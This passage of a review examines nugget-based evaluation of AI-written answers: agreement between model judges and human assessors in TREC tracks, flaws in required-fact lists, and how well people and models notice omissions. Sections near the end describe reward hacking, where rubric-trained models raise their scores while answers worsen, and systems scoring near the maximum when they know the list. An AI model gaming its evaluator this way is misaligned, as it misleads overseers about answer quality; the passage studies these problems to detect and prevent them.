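Later studies do not clearly show that agreement about single answers has improved. In the 2025 RAG track, where GPT-4.1 did the matching, Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern as in 2024. For vital nuggets, agreement with people was weakest when models did everything and strongest when they only matched answers to edited nugget lists.

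For the 20 runs on 22 requests, assessors and GPT-4.1 matched the same answers to the same nugget lists. They ranked 14 of the 190 pairs of runs in opposite orders, and tau calculated from the rounded scores is about 0.84. But GPT-4.1 scored all 20 runs higher than the assessors did, with an average vital strict score of 0.34 compared with their 0.25.

GPT-4.1 therefore credited many facts that the assessors had not found. Even if it had credited every fact they did find, about a quarter of its credits would have been for facts they had not found. For an overseer, this leniency is more dangerous than the strictness GPT-4o showed the year before. The model, the questions and the lists had all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Raising the 2025 scores to correct for the strictness seen in 2024 would have made them less accurate.

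Nor would subtracting a fixed amount have worked. The gap ranged from 0.03 for one run to 0.16 for another.

The track's other measure is the share of a request's parts that an answer covers. On this measure, replacing automatic lists with edited ones brought the automatic scores for single answers closer to the human scores, but agreement on the ranking of runs fell.

*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) tested another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In their TREC track, DRAGUN, systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, assessors did research on the open web and wrote up to ten questions with short answers, which served as the nuggets. They then marked whether each report supported, partly supported, contradicted or did not address each answer.

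The model's ranking of 26 runs agreed closely with the assessors' ranking, with a tau of 0.872. On single verdicts, the model agreed with the assessors 86.7% of the time. However, 86.4% of the assessors' verdicts were that the report did not address the answer at all, so a program that always gave this verdict would have agreed with them almost as often.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50. Chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, given how often the model and the humans used each label, and the actual agreement was halfway between that and 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, and they also report a measure less sensitive to this, which was 0.85. Neither figure measures how often the model missed an omission.

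The 2024 percentages allow a rough comparison with GPT-4o. Its kappa with three labels and the edited lists was somewhere between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on how often it and the assessors both chose partial support. The tasks were too different to show which model was the better judge, but the newer result is no higher than the older one.

Agreement was weaker for reports drawn from news in several languages. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, assessors wrote the nuggets and matched them by hand, and Auto-ARGUE matched the same nuggets with a Llama 3 model. For nugget recall, tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.549. The Pearson correlation for single topics was 0.604, so a linear fit on the automatic scores would explain only about 36% of the variation in the human ones.

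The scores were also far apart. One run ranked fourth in recall among the multilingual runs according to Auto-ARGUE (0.478) but 37th according to the assessors (0.124). Much of this gap may come from citations rather than omitted facts, because a fact counted only if the cited document supported the sentence, and the assessors judged that support more strictly than Auto-ARGUE did. GPT-5 Mini supplied nearly a third of the citation verdicts used in the human scores, because an error had left those citations unjudged.

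Li and colleagues used the same reports to test DoGMaTiQ against fully human scoring. Their tau of 0.734 came from comparing generated nuggets with human-written ones while Auto-ARGUE did the matching for both. When people did the matching on the human side, agreement was lower:

| Compared with fully human scores | Tau, 2024 reports | Tau, 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human nuggets, automatic matching | 0.630 | 0.578 |
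| DoGMaTiQ nuggets, automatic matching | 0.586 | 0.505 |

Here most of the disagreement about systems already appeared with human nuggets, and generating the nuggets automatically as well added comparatively little. Scores for single topics varied widely, although Li and colleagues give no figure for how well those scores agreed. They find this variation unsurprising because choosing nuggets is subjective.

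Li and colleagues got the 0.630 when they repeated an experiment in which Walden and colleagues had found a tau of 0.73. They attribute the difference to randomness in the model's output and to later, stricter versions of Auto-ARGUE. If an overseer updates the software after testing a judge, the test result may no longer apply.

The choice of judge model can also affect scores. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research summaries, repeated its evaluation with three judge models. Nugget coverage was the measure most sensitive to the choice of judge, and the correlation between two judges' scores was not always statistically significant. With only five systems compared, this is weak evidence that the judges really differ, but it is a reason not to assume that one model's error rates apply to another.

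Stronger models than any of these judges are now available, and they may match facts more accurately. Finding out depends partly on what researchers measure. The TREC Auto-Judge pilot mainly measured agreement with the official rankings of four 2025 tracks, using Kendall's tau, which does not test verdicts on single answers.

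## How can a list of required facts go wrong?

Even if a judge matches every fact correctly, the score can be misleading because the nugget list itself is flawed. Assessors often disagree about which facts are vital. Even when they agree, whoever wrote the list may have divided the facts in a way that distorts the score, or relied on documents that lacked something important. The facts may also have changed since the list was written.

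### The size of a fact

The simvastatin summary contained two of the pharmacist's four facts, the drug's effect on cholesterol and the signs of muscle damage. A second pharmacist might agree with the whole list but write the signs as three facts: muscle pain, weakness and dark urine. A third might keep the signs as one fact but split the last into three, which are stopping simvastatin before the antibiotic, staying off it during the course, and restarting it afterwards.

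| How the pharmacist divides the facts | Facts on the list | Facts in the summary | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts, as before | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Signs of muscle damage become three facts | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Stopping simvastatin becomes three facts | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

Splitting a required fact into several can change a summary's recall, even though the summary is the same and just as dangerous. Recall rises if the answer contains the fact that was split, and falls if the answer omits it.

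NIST's definition of a nugget doesn't determine how finely to split facts, because an assessor could give a yes-or-no verdict on every fact in all three lists. *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments* (2024) gives another common definition, the smallest portion of text that is relevant by itself. This definition favours splitting, but people can still disagree about whether "dark urine" is relevant by itself.

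*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) uses a stricter definition of an atomic claim. The claim must be an indivisible fact about one thing or about the relationship between things, keep the meaning of the original text, be worth verifying, and make sense out of context. People can apply a rule of this kind fairly consistently, at least to simple facts. In *NUGGETINDEX*, by Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), two annotators checked 500 facts that a program had extracted from text. About 94% contained exactly one fact, and the annotators agreed on this with a kappa of 0.69.

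A consistent rule makes lists easier to compare, but it doesn't make the pieces equally important. If the rule splits the signs of muscle damage into three, together they will always count three times as much as the clarithromycin warning. A simple correction is to divide the original fact's weight among its parts. If each sign counts as a third of a fact, the summary's recall returns to 2/4. Rating each piece separately for importance, as Jafari and colleagues do, doesn't guarantee that the pieces add up to one fact, because three pieces rated 0.5 total 1.5.

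Precision has the same weakness. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that a text's FActScore can change with the method used to split it into claims. A bad split can also add claims that aren't in the text or leave out some that are.

Small nuggets still help an overseer. If the three signs form one nugget and an answer omits dark urine, the verdict can only be that the nugget is missing or partly present. If each sign is its own nugget, the overseer can see which sign to add.

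### Facts that belong together

Some questions have no fixed set of required facts. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. For other questions, the order of the facts matters. An answer about how an everyday object reached its modern form can describe every milestone correctly and still be wrong if they are out of order.

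*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark that a team at Meta designed to handle such cases. Its 1,813 questions are ones that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as how to prepare the dish on the table. For each question, the list's author first describes a good answer using five types of item. Fixed rules then turn each item into simple yes-or-no checks for a model judge, because models judge separate checks more consistently than a complicated description.

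| Type of item | Example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | What the dish is | One check |
| Strict list | The dish's core ingredients | One check per ingredient |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use an ingredient | "At least N of the following", plus extra credit for naming more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One check per step, plus a check of the order |
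| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One check for the thing compared, plus one per aspect of the comparison |

The author also assigns each item to one of three tiers: answer-critical, valuable or context. Optional parts of an item go one tier lower. Suppose the author lists seven suitable dishes and considers the item critical. The rules produce one critical check, for naming at least two of the seven, and seven valuable checks, one per dish. An answer that names any two dishes passes the critical check. On a flat list of seven required dishes, the same answer would have a recall of 2/7, or 0.29. For lists of more than seven, the rules replace the separate checks with higher thresholds, such as eight out of 15.

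The advice to stop simvastatin, take the antibiotic and then restart simvastatin would work well as a process. The order check covers only the steps that an answer mentions, so an answer with a single step passes. The separate check for each step reveals any omission.

The judge gives each check one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. This separates an omission from a false statement, as question-and-answer nuggets do. The score for each tier is

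Tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The overall score weights the critical tier at 0.6, the valuable tier at 0.3 and the context tier at 0.1. A typical question has about six critical checks. An answer that meets four and misses two scores 4/6, or 0.67, on that tier. If it contradicts one of those two instead of omitting it, the tier score falls to (4 − 2)/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.29.

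The penalty for an omission is much milder. An answer that misses one of six critical checks and meets everything else scores 0.9 overall. Yet the instructions for writing the lists define critical content with the sentence "Missing any one makes the answer effectively wrong or incomplete". Because a score of 0.9 looks reassuring, an overseer would need to see the verdicts on the critical checks.

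Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table gives the results for five of them, in per cent. The last column comes from a version in which the questions name their subject, so the model doesn't have to recognise it in a photograph.

| Model | Score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | Score without photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
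| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Omissions were far more common than false statements for all 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, missed about seven checks for each one it contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 omitted more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored slightly higher on the photo questions, because it contradicted less than half as many checks.

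The ranking hardly depended on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the 14 models identically, and neither favoured its own answers. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, was more lenient but produced much the same order. These comparisons don't show whether the judges agree with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the lists, which a human team then revised. Changing the judge can't show whether the lists are biased towards the kind of facts that Gemini tends to include.

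According to Chen and colleagues, a flat list would be wrong for 98% of the questions, because that share has at least one item that isn't simple knowledge. This figure is probably too high because it includes strict lists, which can be split into separate required checks without losing anything. Flexible lists, which a flat list does distort, appear in 86% of the questions, and processes in 17%. The drafting instructions may have raised these figures too, because they require the model to look for any item that might belong to a larger set and write out the whole set as a list or process.

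As with AND and OR nuggets, choosing the wrong type can hide an omission. If the author puts the medicines to avoid with simvastatin on a flexible list, an answer that omits clarithromycin can still pass the critical check.

### Facts that the sources lacked

A list drawn from a set of documents will miss any fact that none of them contains, such as the clarithromycin warning, which the box in the FDA's notice left out. An answer that adds this warning would therefore get no higher recall than one that omits it. Under NIST's 2003 formula, the answer with the warning could even score lower, because the warning would add to its length without increasing its length allowance.

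The searches used to build a list can miss many relevant passages. In a large collection, nobody can judge every document for every question, so researchers usually judge only a pool of the top results from several search programs and treat everything else as irrelevant. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of tests for medical question answering about mothers and newborns, has 63,650 passages and 3,185 questions, or about 200 million possible pairs. A second round of judging showed that the original pool had held only about half of the relevant passages now known. The share of facts lost may be smaller, since several passages can contain the same fact. But the figure leaves out any relevant passages that both rounds missed.

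One remedy is to keep adding to the pool. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured the problem on four collections by removing the documents that only one of six families of search programs had found. Treating those documents as irrelevant put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Having a language model judge the new documents whenever a system joined the comparison removed all 19 errors. This makes comparisons fairer, but a document still never enters the pool if every system misses it, as could happen to a page with the clarithromycin warning.

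Another remedy is to take the required facts from a different source. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for technical questions, has GPT-4o extract nuggets from questions and answers on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. *Still Fresh?* (2026) reuses some of these nuggets and also runs them as search queries, so the search can match a particular fact as well as the question's wording. The list can then require a fact that an ordinary search would have missed, but it can still omit whatever the person who answered on Stack Overflow forgot.

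For GAMUT, a model audits its draft list and then researches the question again from scratch, so that the draft doesn't limit what it looks for. If the draft names one item from a larger set, the model must search for the rest. That could help with drug interactions, because if a list mentioned only erythromycin, the model would search for other antibiotics. Chen and colleagues found that a second round of auditing and research changed little. Either the lists were nearly complete by then, or the same model kept overlooking the same things. Comparing them with a list from a separate source, such as a pharmacist, would help to show which.

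A fact can also disappear after the search has found it, as when AutoNuggetizer drops an early nugget to make room for a later one. *RAVine* (2025) has a model combine similar nuggets and record which originals went into each new one, so an original missing from the record is easy to spot.

### Questions that every good system answers

Suppose a list for simvastatin has twelve questions. Ten are as basic as "What is simvastatin for?" and the other two cover important warnings. Any competent system will answer the ten basic questions, so an answer that omits both warnings still gets 10/12, or 0.83, and most systems end up with similar scores near the top.

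Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Many Questions* that this fault is common in lists that a model writes from the question alone. Lists based on documents or on systems' answers are more specific, but they can become very long, which makes them expensive because a model has to grade every answer on every item.

Their solution, PrefNugget, builds a list from the differences between good and less good answers:

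1. A model judge compares pairs of answers to the same question and picks the better one.
2. Starting with the strongest answers, a model looks at each pair and writes a factual question that the winner answers much better than the loser. It reuses an earlier question if it can, and adds at most one new question per pair.
3. The process stops at 20 questions, or after 100 pairs.
4. A model grades every answer on each question from 0 to 5.

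For a report on the rising demand for avocados, the first five questions included how many litres of water it takes to grow one avocado in Morocco, and how much the suitable growing area in Mexico could shrink by 2050. A system that writes in general terms is unlikely to answer these correctly.

Dietz and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with NIST's for three TREC tracks from 2025, with mixed results. PrefNugget came closest to the RAG track's ranking based on the share of a request's parts that answers covered, but a combination of all the lists did better for the track's vital nuggets. PrefNugget was also best on DRAGUN, which is about judging news articles. Every method worked well on the multilingual track. Lists written from the question alone did surprisingly well on everything except DRAGUN, and lists of this kind often needed only five questions.

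The paper concludes that nugget lists should be "designed not to be exhaustive, but to be discriminative". That makes sense for comparing systems, but an overseer checking one answer needs almost the opposite. If all the systems omit the clarithromycin warning, or all of them include it, the warning doesn't separate winning answers from losing ones, so PrefNugget has no basis for adding a question about it. The list then won't reveal when a later answer leaves the warning out.

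The scoring also can't be used to find omissions. PrefNugget's best results came from taking each answer's highest grade on any question, so an answer that deals perfectly with one of the 20 questions and ignores the rest would get full marks. Averages of these scores can still rank systems well, because better systems more often earn a high grade on a difficult question.

### Facts that expire

A nugget can become outdated after an assessor writes it. An assessor writing a list in 2020 would have named *Avengers: Endgame* as the highest-grossing film, but *Avatar* retook the record in 2021. A judge using that list today would mark a correct answer as incomplete and give credit to an outdated one.

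Zerhoudi and colleagues designed NuggetIndex to deal with such changes. It isn't a nugget list for scoring answers but a store of facts from which a system retrieves material to write them. The same record-keeping could be applied to a list of required facts. Each record has links to its sources, the dates between which the fact holds, and a status:

- *Active* facts are currently accepted.
- *Deprecated* facts have been replaced.
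- *Contested* facts are ones on which the sources disagree.

The program takes a fact's start date from the text if the text gives one, and otherwise uses the document's date. If it finds no end date, it assumes the fact still holds. It can also use Wikipedia's revision history, treating the removal of a statement as a sign that the fact has ended. When two records disagree about something that can have only one value at a time, such as a company's chief executive, the newer record replaces the older one if at least two independent sources support it. For each query, the program removes expired and deprecated facts before it searches.

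Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers change over time. Among the facts covered by a system with a date filter, 93.1% were valid at the time the question asked about, compared with 84.0% for ordinary passage retrieval. However, the share of relevant nuggets among the top 20 results fell from 0.497 to 0.343, although the paper describes the gain as having "no recall loss". Turning off the date filter raised recall by almost 12 percentage points, so the filter was removing useful facts along with expired ones.

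NuggetIndex detected only two thirds of expired facts. The rest would stay on a list of required facts, and correct answers would lose marks for omitting them. Wrongly removing a warning would do more harm, because no judge would then notice if an answer left it out. Wikipedia editors also delete statements for reasons other than expiry.

The two-source rule protects the index from a single mistaken document, but it could delay an urgent change. If a drug regulator lowered a maximum dose, its notice might at first be the only source, and the new dose would not replace the old one until a second source appeared. For safety information, one authoritative source should probably be enough. The status labels remain largely untested, since only 84 of the 69,903 facts in the main test were deprecated.

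### Systems built around nuggets

Developers who know that evaluators will count nuggets can design systems to cover as many as possible. This can make answers more complete, because a system that identifies what a reader needs before writing is less likely to leave something out.

*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, a system that works in this way. Crucible first writes its own list of 20 question-and-answer nuggets from retrieved documents, much as DoGMaTiQ does. It then searches the documents again for passages that answer each nugget, turns the best passage for each into one sentence with a citation, and combines the sentences into a report.

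In its developers' test on the 2024 multilingual report task, Crucible had a nugget recall of 0.584, compared with 0.508 for the best earlier system and 0.230 for GINGER, another system that organises its writing around nuggets. People wrote the lists used for scoring, and Crucible had no access to them, so its higher recall is reasonable evidence that its reports contained more of what readers needed. The evidence would be stronger if people, rather than Auto-ARGUE, had matched the reports to the lists.

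A second version of Crucible checks its draft sentences with the same prompts that Auto-ARGUE uses. The share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell slightly, to 0.562. Dietz and colleagues warn that the near-perfect citation score may result from using the same prompts for both checking and scoring. They had also worked closely with the organisers of the task and the developers of Auto-ARGUE. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores can approach the maximum when a system knows the nugget list, so evaluators must keep their lists secret.

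Developers can also train a model on nugget scores. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. *KARL* (2026), by the software company Databricks, applies this method to GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model. The model generated its own practice questions and nuggets from a collection of documents, and the developers removed questions that closely resembled those in the test. They trained one version only on TREC-Biogen, where the task is to write biomedical reports, and another on both TREC-Biogen and BrowseComp-Plus, where the task is to find a single name that fits many clues.

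| Test | What an answer must contain | Before training | Trained on reports | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Biogen | Findings from many biomedical papers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 80.2 |
| QAMPARI | Everything that meets a condition | 45.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| FreshStack | The steps of a technical solution | 52.9 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| PMBench | Facts from a company's notes | 33.4 | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| FinanceBench | One figure from a financial report | 72.7 | 68.3 | 76.0 |
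| BrowseComp-Plus | One name | 44.7 | 42.2 | 58.5 |

Training on reports improved the model on all four tests that require several facts, including three it had not trained on. This suggests it learned something general about gathering facts, not just how to score well with one judge. It got worse on the two tests with a single nugget per question, but only by about six questions each, so the drops could be partly chance. They are also consistent with the idea that learning to be thorough made the model somewhat worse at finding one exact answer. Training on both tasks improved all six scores.

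However, all six tests use nugget scoring, so they can't show whether the answers became worse in ways that nuggets don't measure. The version trained on both tasks also stopped early more often than the original model. The developers suggest it may have learned to associate short searches with correct answers. That would be a problem on questions with many required facts.

Studies that used other measures found that a model's score can rise while its answers get worse. These studies trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that can include required facts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divided the criteria for medical answers into two groups. Training improved the model on criteria about coverage but made it worse on physicians' criteria that the training had not used. When two model judges compared the answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's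 answers, one in about two thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared after 2,000 characters. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. A nugget judge could mark the emergency advice as present even though a worried parent could miss it. NIST's original length penalty and the RAG track's 400-word limit both discourage this padding, but a score that only adds up the facts in an answer does not.

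*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out qualities such as accuracy, relevance and conciseness. A stronger judge reduced the first problem. But even with strong judges, the trained model won when the judges used the rubric and lost when they compared the answers without it.

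*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list for long. To detect the problem, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family also grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise well above the other's, the model is probably learning what that judge rewards. This comparison would not expose a fault in the rubric, because both judges use the same one.

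*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training begins and presents this as a complement to methods like Rubric Dropout. For a medical model, this might mean adding a requirement that emergency advice come first. A person or program still has to notice that the requirement is missing, and a model's rising score on the old rubric would not reveal it.

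## Do people and models notice omissions when they have no list?

Overseers rarely have a nugget list. The doctor reading the simvastatin summary would have to think of the clarithromycin warning unprompted, and two classic studies suggest that people do this badly even in their own field. Language models have a similar weakness. Those available in mid-2025 often failed to name the lines missing from an edited text, even though they also had the original. A model can also list what an answer leaves out by comparing the answer with several sources, but it can only find a missing fact this way if one of the sources contains it.

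### The missing branches of a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978, which used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

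Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates, in per cent:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
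| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, with full allowance for the gaps | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave them a total of 39 points. When those branches were missing, the estimate for "all other problems" rose by only 6 points, and most of the rest went to the branches still on the page. Without the battery, fuel and engine branches, that estimate rose by 15 points out of a possible 53. The students made some allowance for the missing branches, but far too little. The instructions had warned them that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility, which suggests that a general disclaimer on an AI answer may not help readers much either.

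The bottom row comes from the first group's opinions, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment doesn't show which group knew more about cars. It does show that estimates depended heavily on what the tree included.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. If drug summaries work the same way, omitting one danger could make the drug seem safer overall.

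The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics' results were slightly better than that. Those who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put "all other problems" at 21.5%, compared with 6.0% for those who saw the full tree. Fully accounting for the missing branches would have raised the figure to 44.1%. The mechanics therefore moved about two fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students had moved about a sixth. Two fifths is still a poor result for professionals, and the two groups had only 16 and 13 mechanics, so the difference from the students may be due to chance.

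Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. These would call for different remedies. Asking a doctor to think of other dangers might help with forgetting, but would do less for a doctor who assumes that a polished summary is complete.

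### What the lawyers didn't find

Lawyers preparing a real case have strong reasons to be thorough. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied the two main defence lawyers in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers' staff searched the evidence, just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages), using STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents containing chosen words.

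The lawyers said that they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and that all of this 75% was essential to the defence. For each of their 51 requests, a paralegal who knew the case ran searches and sent the results to the lawyer, who graded every document and could ask for more searching. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. Blair and Maron took this to mean that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers did not estimate a percentage themselves, so nobody knows exactly how much they thought they had.

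Blair and Maron estimated what the searches had missed by drawing random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own results. Blair and Maron calculated scores for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%, and just one of the 40 searches passed the 75% mark. If a search with these average scores returned 100 documents, the lawyer would see 79 relevant documents and miss about 316 others. True recall was probably even lower, because the samples left out much of the collection and so could not reveal every missed document.

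The main cause was that documents used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", especially when the writer might have been to blame. The minutes of one meeting began with someone remarking that they all knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent a 40-hour week tracing the different names for a single device, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

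Narrowing a search removed irrelevant documents, but it also removed relevant ones without the lawyers noticing. A common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added words until the number was manageable. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a searcher thinks of a particular word, and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. If all these chances are independent, a search that requires five such words will find 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents.

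Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall. Precision was somewhat higher for requests where the lawyer accepted the first set of results (85.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. They also had the lawyers run five of the searches themselves, with an average recall of 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals. This difference was not significant either.

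The lawyers couldn't tell from memory what evidence was missing, but they were much better at judging documents they had in front of them. When Blair and Maron slipped the same documents into later batches, the lawyers graded them almost identically. A nugget list relies on the same ability to recognise important information. A doctor who wouldn't have thought of clarithromycin may still recognise a warning about it as vital on reading it.

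Later discussion of the study has mostly been about search technology and measurement. Salton (1986) pointed out that most automatic systems let users add broader, narrower and related terms, which should help with the vocabulary problem, but the version of STAIRS in the study had a thesaurus tool for this. *STAIRS redux* (Blair, 1996) discussed five main kinds of uncertainty in the recall estimates. Modern search programs can match meanings as well as words, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to them. Old technology is a less convincing explanation for the lawyers' misplaced satisfaction, because people reading search results today still see only what the search returned.

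### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models notice omissions, using a task that needs no knowledge of the subject. A model receives a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 texts are poems, sequences of numbers and proposed software changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. A simple program could find every deleted line by comparing the original with the copy.

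The score is an F-score that weights precision and recall equally, so a model that simply copied out the whole poem would do badly.

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
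| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

No model scored above 40% on the code changes. Reasoning raised the average score by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning text was often several times as long as the original document, perhaps because the models were trying to rebuild the document line by line.

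Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5%. On deleted lines, they scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% respectively. Part of this gap may arise because a line about Hogwarts looks odd in a poem, whereas the text left after a deletion can read quite naturally.

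Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others, because a gap, unlike an added line, gives the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in place of each deleted line. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

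Texts with fewer deletions were harder, particularly among the poems and number sequences, possibly because high deletion rates leave longer gaps, and a model that has started copying out a missing passage can simply continue. An answer that lacks only one important fact may therefore be the hardest kind for an overseer to check.

Fu and colleagues also question whether a model that fails this test can reliably grade answers against a rubric. But a nugget list makes the task easier because the judge has a particular fact to look for. GPT-4o averaged only 42.0% on deleted lines, yet with a nugget list in the 2024 RAG track it missed only about 5% of the omissions that assessors found. Although the texts and measures were very different, and GPT-4o raised many false alarms in the RAG track, the contrast suggests that a list helps a lot.

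All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are not a good guide to current models, which are much more capable. A model that can write and run code could also compare the two texts exactly. But even perfect scores would not show that a model can solve the doctor's problem. Fu and colleagues stress that their test covers only deleted wording, and that a model could solve it and still fail to notice a missing step in an argument or missing evidence.

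### Three ways to compare an answer with its sources

The doctor has no complete original from which someone deleted the clarithromycin warning, but other texts about simvastatin may contain it. Dejl and colleagues developed three methods that use a language model to compare an answer with a set of source texts. Each method produces a list of the source facts that the answer contains and a list of those it lacks, and calculates the same score:

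Score = source facts in the answer ÷ all relevant source facts

This is a form of nugget recall in which a program works out the required facts from the sources each time, so nobody has to write a list. Suppose the doctor gives the program the four-sentence simvastatin summary and three short texts:

- Text 1, for patients: "Simvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol. Dark urine can be a sign of muscle damage."
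- Text 2, on interactions: "Patients must not take clarithromycin with simvastatin."
- Text 3, for pharmacists: "Never combine simvastatin and clarithromycin. If the antibiotic is essential, the patient must stop simvastatin during the course."

The most elaborate method compares individual statements:

1. The model splits the summary and the sources into short statements that make sense by themselves.
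2. It rates each source statement from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, and the program drops those below 3.5. A rating of 3 means that a longer answer could include the fact but doesn't need it, and 5 means that any valid answer must include it.
3. It takes the statements in pairs and decides whether one implies the other.
4. The program merges statements that imply each other. It then counts a source statement as covered if anything in the summary implies it.

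The three texts contain five statements. The two warnings about clarithromycin mean the same thing, so merging them leaves four facts. The summary clearly covers the effect on cholesterol and clearly omits the warning and the advice to stop simvastatin.

It is less certain whether the summary covers the point about dark urine. The summary tells patients to contact their doctor if they notice it, but that sentence alone doesn't imply that dark urine is a sign of muscle damage. A reader would infer this from the previous sentence, which mentions muscle damage. The program might miss the connection because it compares statements without their surroundings. The score is 2/4 if it makes the connection and 1/4 if it doesn't.

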